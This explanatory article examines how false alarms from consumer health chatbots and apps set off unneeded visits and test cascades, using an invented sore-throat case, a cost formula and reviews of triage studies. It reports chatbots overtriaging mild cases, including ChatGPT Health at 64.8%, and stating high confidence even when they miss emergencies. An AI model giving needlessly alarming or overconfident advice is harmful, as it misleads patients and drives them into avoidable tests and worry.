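# The cost of false alarms from consumer AI: how they lead professionals into unneeded tests and treatment

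## What an AI false alarm is and how it leads to further tests

Consumer AI for health is software that people use without a professional, such as chatbots like ChatGPT, phone apps that assess photographs of moles, and watches that check heart rhythm. People use these tools to find out whether something is wrong with them, and some take the answer to a doctor. Sometimes the answer is a *false alarm*, a warning that something needs professional attention when it does not. The answer costs almost nothing, but the expense comes afterwards, when a professional sees the worried person and has to decide whether to order tests. Lawyers and software maintainers face a similar problem.

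### A sore throat

The following case is invented, but it starts from a short patient description written to test OpenAI's health chatbot in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The patient is a 24-year-old man who has had a sore throat for three days, with a temperature of 99.5 °F (37.5 °C), no past illnesses and no trouble eating or drinking. In this version, he is named Owen and also has a cough and a runny nose.

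Owen types his symptoms into a chatbot. According to the answer, a virus is the most likely cause, but he should see a doctor within 48 hours because strep throat, a bacterial infection, can look similar and can lead to complications if untreated. When he adds that he has been tired, the next answer mentions glandular fever and the blood tests that help to detect it.

Owen gets an appointment on Wednesday afternoon. The doctor looks at his throat, feels his neck and thinks he has a cold. Owen asks about strep and glandular fever, and whether a blood test would settle it. He doesn't mention the chatbot. The doctor takes a throat swab and orders a full blood count, which measures the cells in the blood and can show signs of glandular fever. The swab is negative and the blood count shows no sign of glandular fever, but the count of platelets, which help blood to clot, is just above the laboratory's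 upper limit. An ordinary infection can cause that, but occasionally the cause is something worse, so the doctor asks Owen to come back for another count in four weeks.

By Saturday his throat is fine, but Owen has seen the flagged number in his online record and spends several evenings asking the chatbot about platelets. The second count is normal. In all, an illness that went away by itself at about the usual time has led to one appointment, one swab, two blood counts and a month of intermittent worry.

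### The terms, applied to Owen

The chatbot should have told Owen to drink fluids, perhaps take paracetamol, and get help if his throat became rapidly worse or had not started to improve after a week. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, describes acute sore throat as self-limiting. It can last around a week, and most people recover in that time without antibiotics, whether the cause is a virus or a bacterium.

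Physicians set the correct answers for Ramaswamy and colleagues on a four-level scale: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. They put the sore throat at "monitor at home". The advice from Owen's chatbot was two levels too high, an example of *overtriage*, which is advice to seek more urgent care than the case needs. *Undertriage* is advice to seek less urgent care than the case needs, such as telling someone whose inhaler has stopped helping during an asthma attack to book an appointment for tomorrow.

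Overtriage and false alarms overlap but are not the same. If a chatbot sends someone to the emergency department tonight when they need a routine appointment within weeks, that is overtriage but not a false alarm, because the person does need to see a professional. Undertriage has to be measured alongside false alarms, because a chatbot that told everyone to stay home would raise no false alarms but would miss everyone who needs care.

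Owen was never very likely to have strep. The *base rate* is the share of the people asking who have the condition. The CDC, the US public health agency, cites expert estimates that group A strep, the most common bacterial cause, accounts for 5 to 15% of throat infections in adults. Those adults may differ from the ones who consult chatbots at night, but the figure gives a rough idea. The *positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that are correct. If a chatbot sent every adult with a sore throat to a doctor on suspicion of strep, its positive predictive value would equal the base rate, roughly 5 to 15%. For a rare disease, it would be far lower.

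Owen's appointment was an *extra visit*, a visit to a professional that would not have happened without the AI's alarm. This is harder to establish than it looks, because it depends on what he would have done otherwise. If he had already booked the appointment on Tuesday morning, the same late-night answer would have added no visit, though it might still have added the tests. And if a chatbot persuades someone else with a cold not to see a doctor, that saved visit should be subtracted from the extra visits.

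According to the CDC, patients with clear viral symptoms don't need testing for strep, and a cough and a runny nose point towards a virus. The strep swab was therefore *low-value care*, meaning tests or treatment whose expected benefit does not justify their harm and cost. It was low-value because of what the doctor knew before taking it, not because it came back negative, as plenty of worthwhile tests do. Some cases are debatable, and Kim, Daly and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Test for Prostate Cancer Screening* that health researchers have no agreed meaning of "value".

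If the doctor ordered the tests mainly because a missed diagnosis might lead to a complaint, they were *defensive medicine*, care that a professional gives mainly to lower the risk of being sued or blamed. The same tests would cost just as much but would not be defensive medicine if the doctor ordered them mainly to reassure a worried man. Whether care is defensive depends on the professional's motive, while whether it is low-value depends on its expected benefit, so a test can easily be one without being the other.

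The high platelet count was an *incidental finding*, an abnormality revealed by a test that nobody was looking for. *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey* (Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues, 2019), which surveyed American physicians, defines the term slightly more narrowly, as "actionable results that are unrelated to why one ordered the tests". The word "actionable" excludes abnormalities that no doctor would follow up.

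Findings like this one arise partly from how laboratories define normal. A reference range usually covers the middle 95% of healthy people, so a healthy person has a one in twenty chance of falling outside it on any single measurement. A full blood count is ordered as one test but reports a dozen or so measurements. If ten measurements were independent, a healthy person would have about a 40% chance of at least one abnormal value. The real chance is lower because the measurements are not independent.

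The remaining item, the second blood count, is the hardest to judge. Borderline results sometimes reflect early disease. *Exploration of reasons for primary care testing (the Why Test study)*, an audit of British general practices, gives the example of slightly raised platelets, which are associated with cancer. Repeating the test was defensible once the first result was known, but the mistake came earlier. This is typical of a *care cascade*, a chain of tests and treatments in which the result of each prompts the next.

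### False alarm, overdiagnosis and miscalibration

In another version of the story, the doctor feels a swollen gland in Owen's neck and orders an ultrasound to be safe. The gland is only reacting to the cold, but the scan also shows a small lump in the thyroid. A needle biopsy correctly identifies the lump as cancer. A surgeon removes the thyroid, and Owen takes hormone tablets for the rest of his life.

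Some thyroid cancers grow so slowly that they never cause symptoms. If Owen's was one of these, his case was one of *overdiagnosis*, which is a correct diagnosis of a condition that would never have harmed the patient. Brodersen (2017), in *How to conduct research on overdiagnosis*, distinguishes this from overtreatment, which people often confuse with it. In that case, the overdiagnosis had already happened when the biopsy report arrived, and removing his thyroid was overtreatment.

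Patients normally learn through follow-up that an alarm was false. Owen's strep swab, for example, came back clear, and he has no disease that needs a doctor. Patients can't learn that they were overdiagnosed, because after the operation nobody can find out what the tumour would have done if left alone. Researchers can only estimate overdiagnosis across a population, typically where diagnoses of early cancer rise steeply while rates of late-stage cancer and death do not change.

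This makes the harm hard to count. In the medical record, the Owen who lost his thyroid is a success. A chatbot sent him to a doctor, the doctor found cancer, and he is alive. He will probably believe the chatbot saved his life, and he may be right, because some thyroid cancers do kill. But if his would never have killed him, a tally of hits and misses will count the most harmful outcome here as a benefit.

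Miscalibration is a different fault. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statement turns out true. Suppose a chatbot gives each of a thousand adults with sore throats a 10% chance of strep, and a hundred of them turn out to have it. The chatbot is perfectly calibrated, but if it advises all thousand to see a doctor about strep, nine hundred will go without having it. A well-calibrated system can therefore produce many false alarms. These come from the threshold, which is the lowest probability its developers think is worth a visit.

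If a chatbot put the chance of strep at 90% for the same thousand people and sent them all to the doctor, it would be badly miscalibrated but would raise exactly the same number of false alarms. The miscalibration would change how people react, because someone who has read "90%" is more likely to go and harder to reassure on arrival. Miscalibration and false alarms also need different remedies. Better calibration makes the stated chance accurate, whereas a higher threshold for sending people to the doctor reduces false alarms but misses more disease.

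The term "false alarm" is also ambiguous. Suppose a man with crushing chest pain goes to the emergency department on a chatbot's advice, and his heart turns out to be healthy. The alarm was false in that he didn't have the disease, but correct given what he could report at the time, since anyone with that pain needs a professional. Physicians who grade triage advice generally judge it by whether the person needed care at the time, while someone evaluating a heart-rhythm watch is more likely to check whether the wearer had the rhythm disorder. Need at the time is the better standard for measuring waste, because the man with chest pain needed to be examined even though his heart was healthy. Counts of false alarms based on the final diagnosis will include some necessary visits like his.

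### Where the idea of a cascade comes from

Doctors were describing cascades long before chatbots existed. Mold and Stein (1986) set out the idea in *The cascade effect in the clinical care of patients*, a short article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Kim and colleagues quote a definition of a cascade as a process that, "once started, proceeds stepwise to its full, seemingly inevitable, conclusion". Anyone involved could stop the process, but the conclusion seems inevitable because, at each step, continuing looks more reasonable than stopping.

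Richard Deyo, a physician and health researcher, applied the idea to medical technology in a 2002 review. In Deyo's account, a cascade can begin with an unnecessary test, an unexpected result, or the patient's or physician's anxiety, and it ends in ill-advised tests or treatment that may do avoidable harm. Examples include growths found by chance on head and body scans, and spinal abnormalities unrelated to the patient's back pain. Deyo blamed cascades largely on errors of judgement, such as failing to understand how likely a false positive is or finding ambiguity hard to tolerate. Spare capacity and financial incentives could make the problem worse.

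*Curbing Cascades of Care* (Ganguli, 2022) draws on both accounts and gives a fuller example than Owen's. Rodrigo, a healthy man of 30, goes for an annual check-up. His physician hears a heart murmur, probably harmless, and orders a heart ultrasound, which suggests high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Rodrigo sees a cardiologist and then goes into hospital, where doctors pass a catheter into the right side of his heart to measure the pressure directly and find that it is normal.

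Ganguli's point is that every step in a story like this seems to follow rationally from the one before. The case report *When Numbers Lie* illustrates this with a patient whose blood sample gave a falsely low haemoglobin value. The value suggested dangerous bleeding, so the team gave a transfusion and did an urgent endoscopy, which found nothing. Given that value and a possible haemorrhage to rule out, the doctors acted reasonably.

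Not every cascade is a waste. Kim and colleagues point out that cascades can also follow high-value care, and a chain of tests that starts from a chance finding sometimes leads to the discovery of a cancer that surgeons can still remove. The cost of false alarms should include only the cascades set off by an unneeded visit, though even those occasionally reveal something useful.

### What consumer AI changes

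Rodrigo's cascade began when a physician examined him with a stethoscope, whereas Owen started his own. Deyo had already listed patients' anxiety as a trigger, and people have long frightened themselves by looking up their symptoms in medical books. But a chatbot can raise an alarm for anyone with a phone, while an alarm from a professional requires an appointment, and appointments are scarce.

Consumer AI is available at any hour. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that most healthcare conversations in ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, when there is often nobody else to ask. It also costs the user next to nothing. Thurrott's *Health in ChatGPT is Rolling Out to All US Users* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI opened ChatGPT's health feature to all adult users in the United States, including those on the free plan. With so little cost or waiting, people can ask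 about symptoms too slight to justify calling a clinic, and they can ask again ten minutes later.

The form of the answer has changed as well. A search engine returned a page of links, and readers had to work out which ones applied. In InSight+'s *When your patient arrives with an AI self-diagnosis* (2026), David Fraile-Navarro, a generative AI researcher at Macquarie University who trained as a general practitioner, said that AI instead gives a full explanation, which may be right or wrong, and builds it around what the person has typed in about past illnesses and earlier tests. Patients can then arrive believing in a diagnosis and with particular investigations in mind. Owen came with the names of two diseases and a request for a blood test. If he had used a search engine, he might have come with a sore throat and a vague worry, which a doctor could more easily settle by talking.

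Doctors often don't know that a patient has consulted a chatbot. Emily Kirkpatrick, a clinical lecturer in Adelaide, told InSight+ that only one patient had ever volunteered this information. That patient had uploaded photographs of a skin lesion to ChatGPT, which advised seeing a GP and asking for a referral to a dermatologist for a biopsy. Kirkpatrick considered this advice correct, although the route was the same as Owen's, from a chatbot to a doctor to a test.

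### From the question to the cost

Estimating what false alarms cost means following Owen's path with numbers in place of anecdotes. The steps are these:

1. The alarm. How often does AI advice send people to a professional when they don't need one, given how rare the disease is among those who ask?
2. The visit. How many people ask, and how many of those who get a false alarm make an extra visit because of it?
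3. The order. How often does a professional who doubts the alarm order a test anyway?
4. The cascade. What further tests and treatments follow, and how much harm do they do, overdiagnosis included?
5. The total. What does all this add up to in money, time and health, after subtracting the visits that AI advice prevents and the illness that it catches early, and adding the harm from illness that it misses?

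## The formula for the cost, and why rare diseases make false alarms common

The cost of false alarms is roughly a string of numbers multiplied together, one for each step between a chatbot's answer and a doctor's bill. For one country over one year:

> Cost = people asking × questions each × share answered with a false alarm × share who make an extra visit because of it × (cost of the visit + tests + expected cascade) − care that AI advice prevents + harm of the illness it misses

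| Factor | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| People asking | Everyone who puts a health question to an AI tool | people per year |
| Questions each | Health problems raised per person, counting one sitting as one question | questions per person |
| Share answered with a false alarm | False alarms divided by all answers | 0 to 1 |
| Share who make an extra visit | Extra visits divided by false alarms | 0 to 1 |
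| Visit and tests | Average cost, including visits where the professional orders nothing | money per extra visit |
| Expected cascade | Cost of each possible follow-up times its probability, added up | money per extra visit |
| Care prevented | Visits and tests that people skip because of a reassuring answer | money per year |
| Harm of missed illness | Harm from care that AI advice delays, less the gain from illness it catches early | healthy life lost, or its price in money |

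Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask ten questions each and a fifth of the answers are false alarms. If one false alarm in twenty leads to an extra visit, and each visit with everything that follows costs $300, the 2,000 false alarms lead to 100 extra visits and a total cost of $30,000.

Multiplying averages like this is accurate only if the factors are unrelated, and they probably aren't. Anxious people may ask more questions and also go to the doctor more readily. Suppose half of the 1,000 people ask two questions each and act on 2% of their false alarms, while the other half ask eighteen and act on 8%. The averages per person are still ten questions and 5%, but there are 148 extra visits instead of 100.

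The expected cascade is also easy to get wrong, because rare events can account for most of it. If one extra visit in ten leads to a $50 repeat blood test and one in 200 leads to a $10,000 operation, the expected cascade is $55 per visit, and $50 of that comes from the operation. A study of a hundred patients could easily include no operations, which would give an estimate of $5.

The formula also leaves out tests that a false alarm adds to a visit the patient had already booked. An estimate based on extra visits has to add those tests separately.

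### The choice of comparison

The number of extra visits depends on what people would have done without the chatbot. Say 300 out of 1,000 people with minor complaints see a doctor after asking a chatbot. If 200 of them would have gone with no advice at all, 290 after a web search and 220 after ringing a nurse, the same chatbot causes 100 extra visits, or 10, or 80. (These numbers are invented as well.)

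The best evidence comparing chatbots with web search comes from Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants were randomly assigned to use one of three chatbots or to join a control group, which used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Chatbot users chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, and both groups tended to underestimate the urgency. Users of one chatbot, GPT-4o, tended to choose more urgent care than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

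So a chatbot might raise many false alarms and still cause few extra visits compared with a search engine. But the models in that trial are now old, and people may behave differently with their own symptoms. The trial also fixed the number of questions. If a free chatbot leads people to ask about things they would never have looked up, its effect on those questions should be compared with getting no advice, not with using a search engine.

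Nurse lines are a stricter comparison, and the nurses also make mistakes in both directions. Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, had physicians assess 1,294 recorded calls to Danish out-of-hours services. Nurses, who worked with decision software, overtriaged 9.1% of their calls and undertriaged 3.7%. General practitioners overtriaged 4.3% and undertriaged 7.3%. To estimate the net cost of replacing the nurses with a chatbot, we would therefore subtract the cost of the nurses' false alarms and their wages.

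The software behind such lines can be cautious by design. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* (Fogelson, Russi and colleagues, 2026) examined an American line on which nurses could ask an emergency physician for a second opinion. In 15,196 consultations, the physician chose less urgent care than the software 34% of the time and more urgent care 10% of the time. The line encouraged nurses to consult when the software recommended immediate care, so those percentages don't describe the line's calls in general. Of the patients whom the physician moved to less urgent care, 32% went to an emergency department within 72 hours anyway. A reassuring answer from a chatbot doesn't reliably prevent a visit either, so it would be a mistake to subtract one visit for each such answer.

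To estimate the cost to society, it makes sense to compare the AI with whatever each person would have done without it, which is close to what Bean and colleagues allowed their control group. A comparison with a nurse line is more useful to a health service deciding which of the two to offer.

### Who bears the cost

The patient pays any fee, loses time and worries. *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result* (White and Algeri, 2023) lists stress, strained relationships and unnecessary invasive procedures among the harms of a false positive. It also cites evidence that people who have had a false positive are less likely to attend their next screening, so a false alarm now can contribute to a missed disease later.

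The payer (an insurer or a public health service) usually covers most of the price of the visit and the tests. If the patient pays $30 of a $150 visit, the payer's share is $120. Counting the full $150 for each of them would double the cost of the visit.

The cost of a false alarm to the professional depends on the contract. Graversen and colleagues compared two Danish services, one that pays its doctors a fee for each service and one that pays staff by the hour. An unneeded consultation brings the fee-paid doctors extra income but only gives the hourly staff more work. For society as a whole, the fee only transfers money, and the real cost is the time, equipment and materials that somebody else could have used.

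False alarms also make other patients wait longer, which doesn't appear on any bill. England's urgent cancer referrals give an idea of the pressure, although they come from professionals rather than chatbots. According to *Two-Week Wait Gastrointestinal (GI) Cancer Pathway*, these referrals rose by 145% between 2009 and 2019, while confirmed cancers rose by 61%. Cancer Research UK's *Just half of urgently referred cancer patients are diagnosed on time* (2025) reported that only about half of the urgently referred people who had cancer were diagnosed within the 28-day target. Rising referrals are only one possible reason for the delays, but everyone on that pathway needs the same scanners and specialists.

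The delay that an extra visit causes also depends on how busy the clinic is. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of the time that the clinic is busy. About 6% more patients will take a clinic from 90% busy to 95% and roughly double the wait, while an extra visit to a half-empty clinic delays hardly anyone.

### Why rare diseases give mostly false alarms

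Two numbers describe how accurate a test is. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease who get an alarm, and *specificity* is the share of people without it who don't. *AI-based skin cancer detection* (Venkatesh, Raza and Kvedar, 2023) cites a sensitivity of 87 to 95% and a specificity of 70 to 78% for a phone app that assesses photographs of skin.

Suppose 10,000 people use an app with 95% sensitivity and 75% specificity, and 1% of them have the disease. The app correctly alerts 95 of the 100 people who have it. It also alerts a quarter of the 9,900 who don't, which is 2,475 people. Only 95 of the 2,570 alarms are correct, so the positive predictive value is 3.7%. If the specificity were 95%, there would be 495 false alarms and the positive predictive value would be 16%.

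Better sensitivity would hardly help. An app that caught all 100 cases at 75% specificity would have a positive predictive value of 3.9%. Specificity would have to be about 99% for half the alarms to be correct.

The number of false alarms barely depends on how rare the disease is, because nearly everyone is well either way. What shrinks is the number of correct alarms:

| Share of users with the disease | Correct alarms, 75% specificity | Correct alarms, 95% specificity |
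|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 68% |
| 1% | 3.7% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

The base rate here is the share of people using the app who have the disease. If free, instant answers attract people with milder complaints, the base rate falls, and a larger share of the app's alarms are false even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

People often use "false alarm rate" to mean either the share of people without the disease who get an alarm or the share of alarms that are false. In the first example, these are 25% and 96%. The cost formula uses a third figure, false alarms as a share of all answers, which is 2,475 out of 10,000, or just under 25%. This is a little too high if some of those 2,475 people had a mole that a doctor should have looked at anyway.

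### When an alarm is worth raising

It doesn't follow that the alarms were a mistake. That depends on what each error costs. Let p be the chance that the person needs a professional, C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative). If the adviser raises the alarm, it will be false with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the adviser stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_FN. The alarm is worth raising when silence would cost more:

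> p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

> p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to chatbots. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as making an unnecessary referral, the chatbot should refer anyone whose chance of an emergency is above 1 in 11. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 51, or about 2%.

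Suppose 1,000 people each have a 3% chance of a serious disease, and their adviser is perfectly calibrated. With a cost ratio of 50, raising the alarm for everyone produces 970 false alarms, which cost 970 units, while staying silent produces 30 misses, which cost 1,500. The adviser should therefore send all 1,000 to a doctor, even though 97% of them don't have the disease.

NICE uses a similar figure for cancer, basing urgent referral on symptoms with at least a 3% chance of being due to cancer, with a lower threshold for children. The guideline's developers wanted to go below 5% to improve diagnosis, and settled on 3% after considering the financial cost and clinical drawbacks of referring more people. At exactly 3%, there are about 32 people without cancer for each one who has it. *Transforming post pandemic cancer services* reports that the share of urgent referrals that turned out to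 be cancer fell from 10% to 6% between 2009/10 and 2021/22, while the share of cancers found by this route rose from 41% to over 54%. In trauma care, *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* notes that the American College of Surgeons has suggested that 25 to 35% overtriage is acceptable, compared with 5% undertriage.

Doctors know the rule from treatment decisions. *How do physicians decide to treat* illustrates it with a sore throat, for which a doctor prescribes antibiotics once strep seems likely enough. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn that the probability and the cost have to be separate quantities. If p is the chance of having strep, the cost of a miss should take into account that most strep clears up without complications. If p is the chance of a complication, it already takes this into account, and adjusting the cost as well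 counts it twice and sets the threshold too high.

The cost ratio is the harder problem. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how heavily the patient weighs the harm of treatment against the harm of the disease. Someone who dreads biopsies will reasonably want a higher threshold than someone who dreads cancer. The ratio also depends on whose costs are counted. A company can face a lawsuit over a missed emergency, but it doesn't pay for unneeded visits. If its developers counted only the company's costs, C_FP would be close to zero and the chatbot would send nearly everyone to a doctor.

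The ratio can determine which chatbot scores best. In *IyawoBench v2.0*, Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) tested three language models on 200 invented patients modelled on records from Nigerian clinics. When they gave the worst kind of missed emergency a weight of 50 and unneeded referrals a low penalty, a rule that sent everybody to hospital immediately beat all three models. When they gave unneeded referrals a high penalty, a small model scored best, although it had told 77 of 100 emergency patients to go that day rather than at once. Both authors work for a company that provides clinical AI. Half of their test patients were emergencies, and the rule of sending everyone would do far worse at a realistic base rate.

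### What calibration changes

A high rate of false alarms, then, does not prove that an adviser is miscalibrated. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that in a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health overtriaged 64.8% of the cases that belonged at home. A low threshold, inflated probabilities or an inability to tell mild cases from serious ones could explain that. The same product undertriaged 51.6% of the emergencies, so a simple policy of caution cannot explain its results. Thresholds still could, because a four-level scale has three of them, and a chatbot can be too quick to recommend a doctor and too slow to recommend the emergency department.

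An error count alone can't show which of these faults a model has. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability of an emergency in one query and for a triage decision in another, then worked out which cost ratio best explained the decisions. The models assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen emergency than to a randomly chosen non-emergency 95 to 99% of the time. But their implied cost ratios varied widely, even between settings of the same model, and most gave poorly calibrated probabilities. So one system can rank cases well and still have poor calibration and an arbitrary threshold.

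Miscalibration creates false alarms when it pushes people over the threshold. If a chatbot reports every 1% risk as 5%, a 2% threshold will send everyone with a 1% risk to a doctor unnecessarily. Yamin and colleagues suggest that developers can correct for a consistent error like this by moving the threshold until it gives the right decisions on cases that clinicians have reviewed, though the stated probabilities would still be wrong.

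That matters because, as with the strep warning, people act on the words. One participant in the trial by Bean and colleagues justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". "About 97 in 100 moles like this are harmless, but a doctor should look at it this month" and "this looks like melanoma" may both be responses to the same 3% risk. In the formula, the first wording doesn't change the number of false alarms, but it probably lowers the share of people who act on them and the cost of what follows.

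A chatbot's stated confidence may give the user very little information about whether its answer is right. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) asked each chatbot to rate its confidence. The rating was "high" in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which the chatbot missed an emergency. The chatbots ranked the cases similarly by urgency and differed mainly in their thresholds.

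### Asking again and again

Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over many questions. If each answer has a chance f of being a false alarm, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one in n questions is 1 − (1 − f)^n. At f = 10%, someone who asks ten questions has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm. White and Algeri used this formula to estimate the lifetime chance of a false positive for healthy people who follow American screening guidelines for five cancers and six sexually transmitted infections. They estimated 85.5% for women and 38.9% for men in the baseline groups, who don't smoke and have no other reason for extra tests.

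A single question can also give a chatbot several chances to raise a false alarm. If it considers twenty unrelated rare diseases with 98% specificity for each, it will tell about a third of healthy people that they might have at least one of them.

The assumption of independence often fails, however. *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms* followed women through ten rounds of mammography. The risk of a false positive was 4.1% in the first round and about half that in the second. If the first-round risk had continued, 34% of the women would have had at least one false positive after ten rounds, but the study's figure was 18.2%. The ten-round figure was also higher among women with a history of a breast lump (45.2%) than among the rest (17.2%).

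Chatbots can repeat themselves even more closely. When Weilnhammer and colleagues sent the same message three times, they got almost the same triage level each time. A user who gets a false alarm and asks again in the same words will probably get it again, and may take it as confirmation even though it adds almost no information. Changing the words can change the answer, though. Bean and colleagues describe two people who sent very similar messages about symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

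The expected number of false alarms is n × f whether or not the answers are independent, so the first part of the cost formula still holds. Dependence changes who gets the alarms, and therefore how many visits they cause. Ten people with one false alarm each might make several extra visits between them, while one person with ten false alarms about the same mole might make only one.

Anxious users who reword the question until they get an alarming answer are a worse case, because they ask again only after a reassuring one. *Modeling Cervical Cancer Screening Strategies With Varying Levels of Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* modelled the clinical equivalent, retesting women whose result was negative. Retesting reduced missed cases but increased false positives. A healthy person who stops only at an alarm always ends with a false one, and takes that answer to the doctor.

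## Measuring how often AI health advice raises a false alarm

The cost formula requires the share of answers that are false alarms. Records of real conversations don't show whether the person asking needed a doctor, so researchers invent cases, decide what the right advice would be, and count how often a chatbot gives different advice. The rates of excess caution they report range from 1% to 95%. Much of that spread comes from what the researchers asked and whom they counted, though chatbots also differ.

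### How researchers build a triage test

Tests of AI health advice usually use vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients, like the sore-throat case behind Owen's story. Vignettes tend to be tidier than what a patient would type. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that even first-person vignettes give exact durations and the number of times an inhaler was used, so their writer has already done part of the triage.

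The mix of cases is artificial too. Emergencies are rare in real life, so researchers add extra ones to measure how often the AI misses them. The health technology company Verily tested its own symptom assistant this way, on 770 invented cases, of which 406 were urgent and only 59 could be managed at home (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*).

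Someone then has to decide the right answer for each case, and physicians disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues asked five physicians to review each case, took the most common answer, and settled ties in favour of more urgent care. Settling ties in favour of less urgent care raised the assistant's overtriage rate from 11.0% to 13.8%, with no change in its advice. Where all five physicians agreed, the rate was 1.0% (1 of 97 cases).

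Researchers also have to choose the format of the answer. A single letter on a scale from "stay home" to "emergency department" is easy to score, but no chatbot talks to its users like that. If the chatbot answers in prose, a judge (often another language model) has to assign the answer to a category. A careless judge could count "It's probably a cold, but see a doctor if it isn't better in a week" as a referral, when it is advice to stay home unless the symptoms persist.

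Finally, the same false alarms can give very different percentages, depending on which group they are divided by. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviews a Dutch study that compared a phone app's advice with a nurse's for 126 people. The app told ten people to call a doctor when the nurse would not have. Those ten are 8% of the whole group, but 26% of the 38 people who had no need to call, a number implied by the study's accuracy figures. The 26% is better for comparing tools because it doesn't depend on how many people in the group were sick.

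### The test of ChatGPT Health

The 64.8% overtriage rate for ChatGPT Health comes from Ramaswamy and colleagues, who wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, making 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added examination findings or test results. They tested each vignette in 16 variants, changing the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care. This gave 960 responses. The headline figures come from the half of the vignettes that had a single correct level of urgency.

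Eight of the vignettes described patients who needed only home care. ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor in 83 of its 128 responses to them. Most of the 83 recommended a scheduled visit, which was one level too high, and none recommended the emergency department. All 83 were both overtriage and false alarms. Still, 128 responses to eight vignettes carry much less information than responses to 128 different patients would, and a different set of eight minor complaints could have given a quite different figure.

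For patients who could safely stay home, 95.3% of the product's responses were too urgent when the vignettes gave only symptoms, compared with 34.4% when they also included findings. In the sore-throat case, 13 of 16 responses were too urgent with symptoms alone, and some said the patient needed to be checked for strep. None were too urgent once the vignette included a negative strep test and a normal white cell count. The chatbot therefore consistently advised him to stay home only after he'd had tests that the physicians thought he didn't need. Someone asking from home doesn't have such results, so the higher figure is more relevant to consumers, though it rests on four vignettes.

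ChatGPT Health also undertriaged in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), the result that made the study famous. These responses too came from only four vignettes, covering two conditions, and asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test with stroke, meningitis and other textbook emergencies, it did not undertriage in any of 128 responses.

A four-level scale partly builds in this mix of too much caution with mild cases and too little with emergencies, because errors on the mildest cases can only overstate urgency and errors on emergencies can only understate it. A chatbot that picked levels at random would overtriage 75% of the mildest cases and undertriage 75% of the emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the product tends to choose the middle levels, where it did much better. It was right in 93.0% of responses for patients who should see a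 doctor within weeks and 76.9% for those who should see one within 24 to 48 hours.

### The dispute over the answer format

Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to answer with a letter from A to D, using only the information in the message, even if it would normally have asked a question first. Real users impose none of these rules, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues investigated how much of the result was due to the rules.

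The researchers first tested cases of their own, where letting the models answer freely appeared to make a large difference. On an asthma emergency, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of 25 attempts when it had to give a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose it in 4 attempts with a letter and in all 25 with free answers. The researchers then ran the original 60 vignettes through six models, and free answers no longer helped. On the four emergency vignettes, the models undertriaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the cases were rewritten in a patient's words, the models undertriaged 50% of the time if they answered in prose and 21% if they had to give a letter.

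The 50% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Typical answers told the patient to be seen that day, or to check their blood sugar and go to the emergency department if it was high. The judges scored these answers as "within 24 to 48 hours", one level below the official answer. A physician who reviewed a sample of the models' answers also often disagreed with the official answers. In a follow-up on 15 contested cases, the physician's choice fell within the official range only six times.

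So the emergency figure is fragile, but the replication casts less doubt on the overtriage figure. When the six models answered in prose, two AI judges made 1,440 judgements in total and found overtriage in 170 (12%) and undertriage in 137. The 12% can't be compared with the 64.8%, because most of the 60 vignettes describe people who did need a doctor. ChatGPT Health was right on 80.0% of the same vignettes and the six models on 81.8%, so it doesn't seem to have been unusually bad. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and they acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

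Much of the advice in the replication was conditional. About 60% of the prose answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient hadn't mentioned, and 37% asked a question. "See a doctor if it gets worse" leads to a visit only from people who get worse, while the letter for "see a doctor within weeks" counts against the chatbot every time. Requiring a letter answer therefore probably overstates false alarms somewhat, and only a test with several turns would show by how much.

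### Other tests of triage advice

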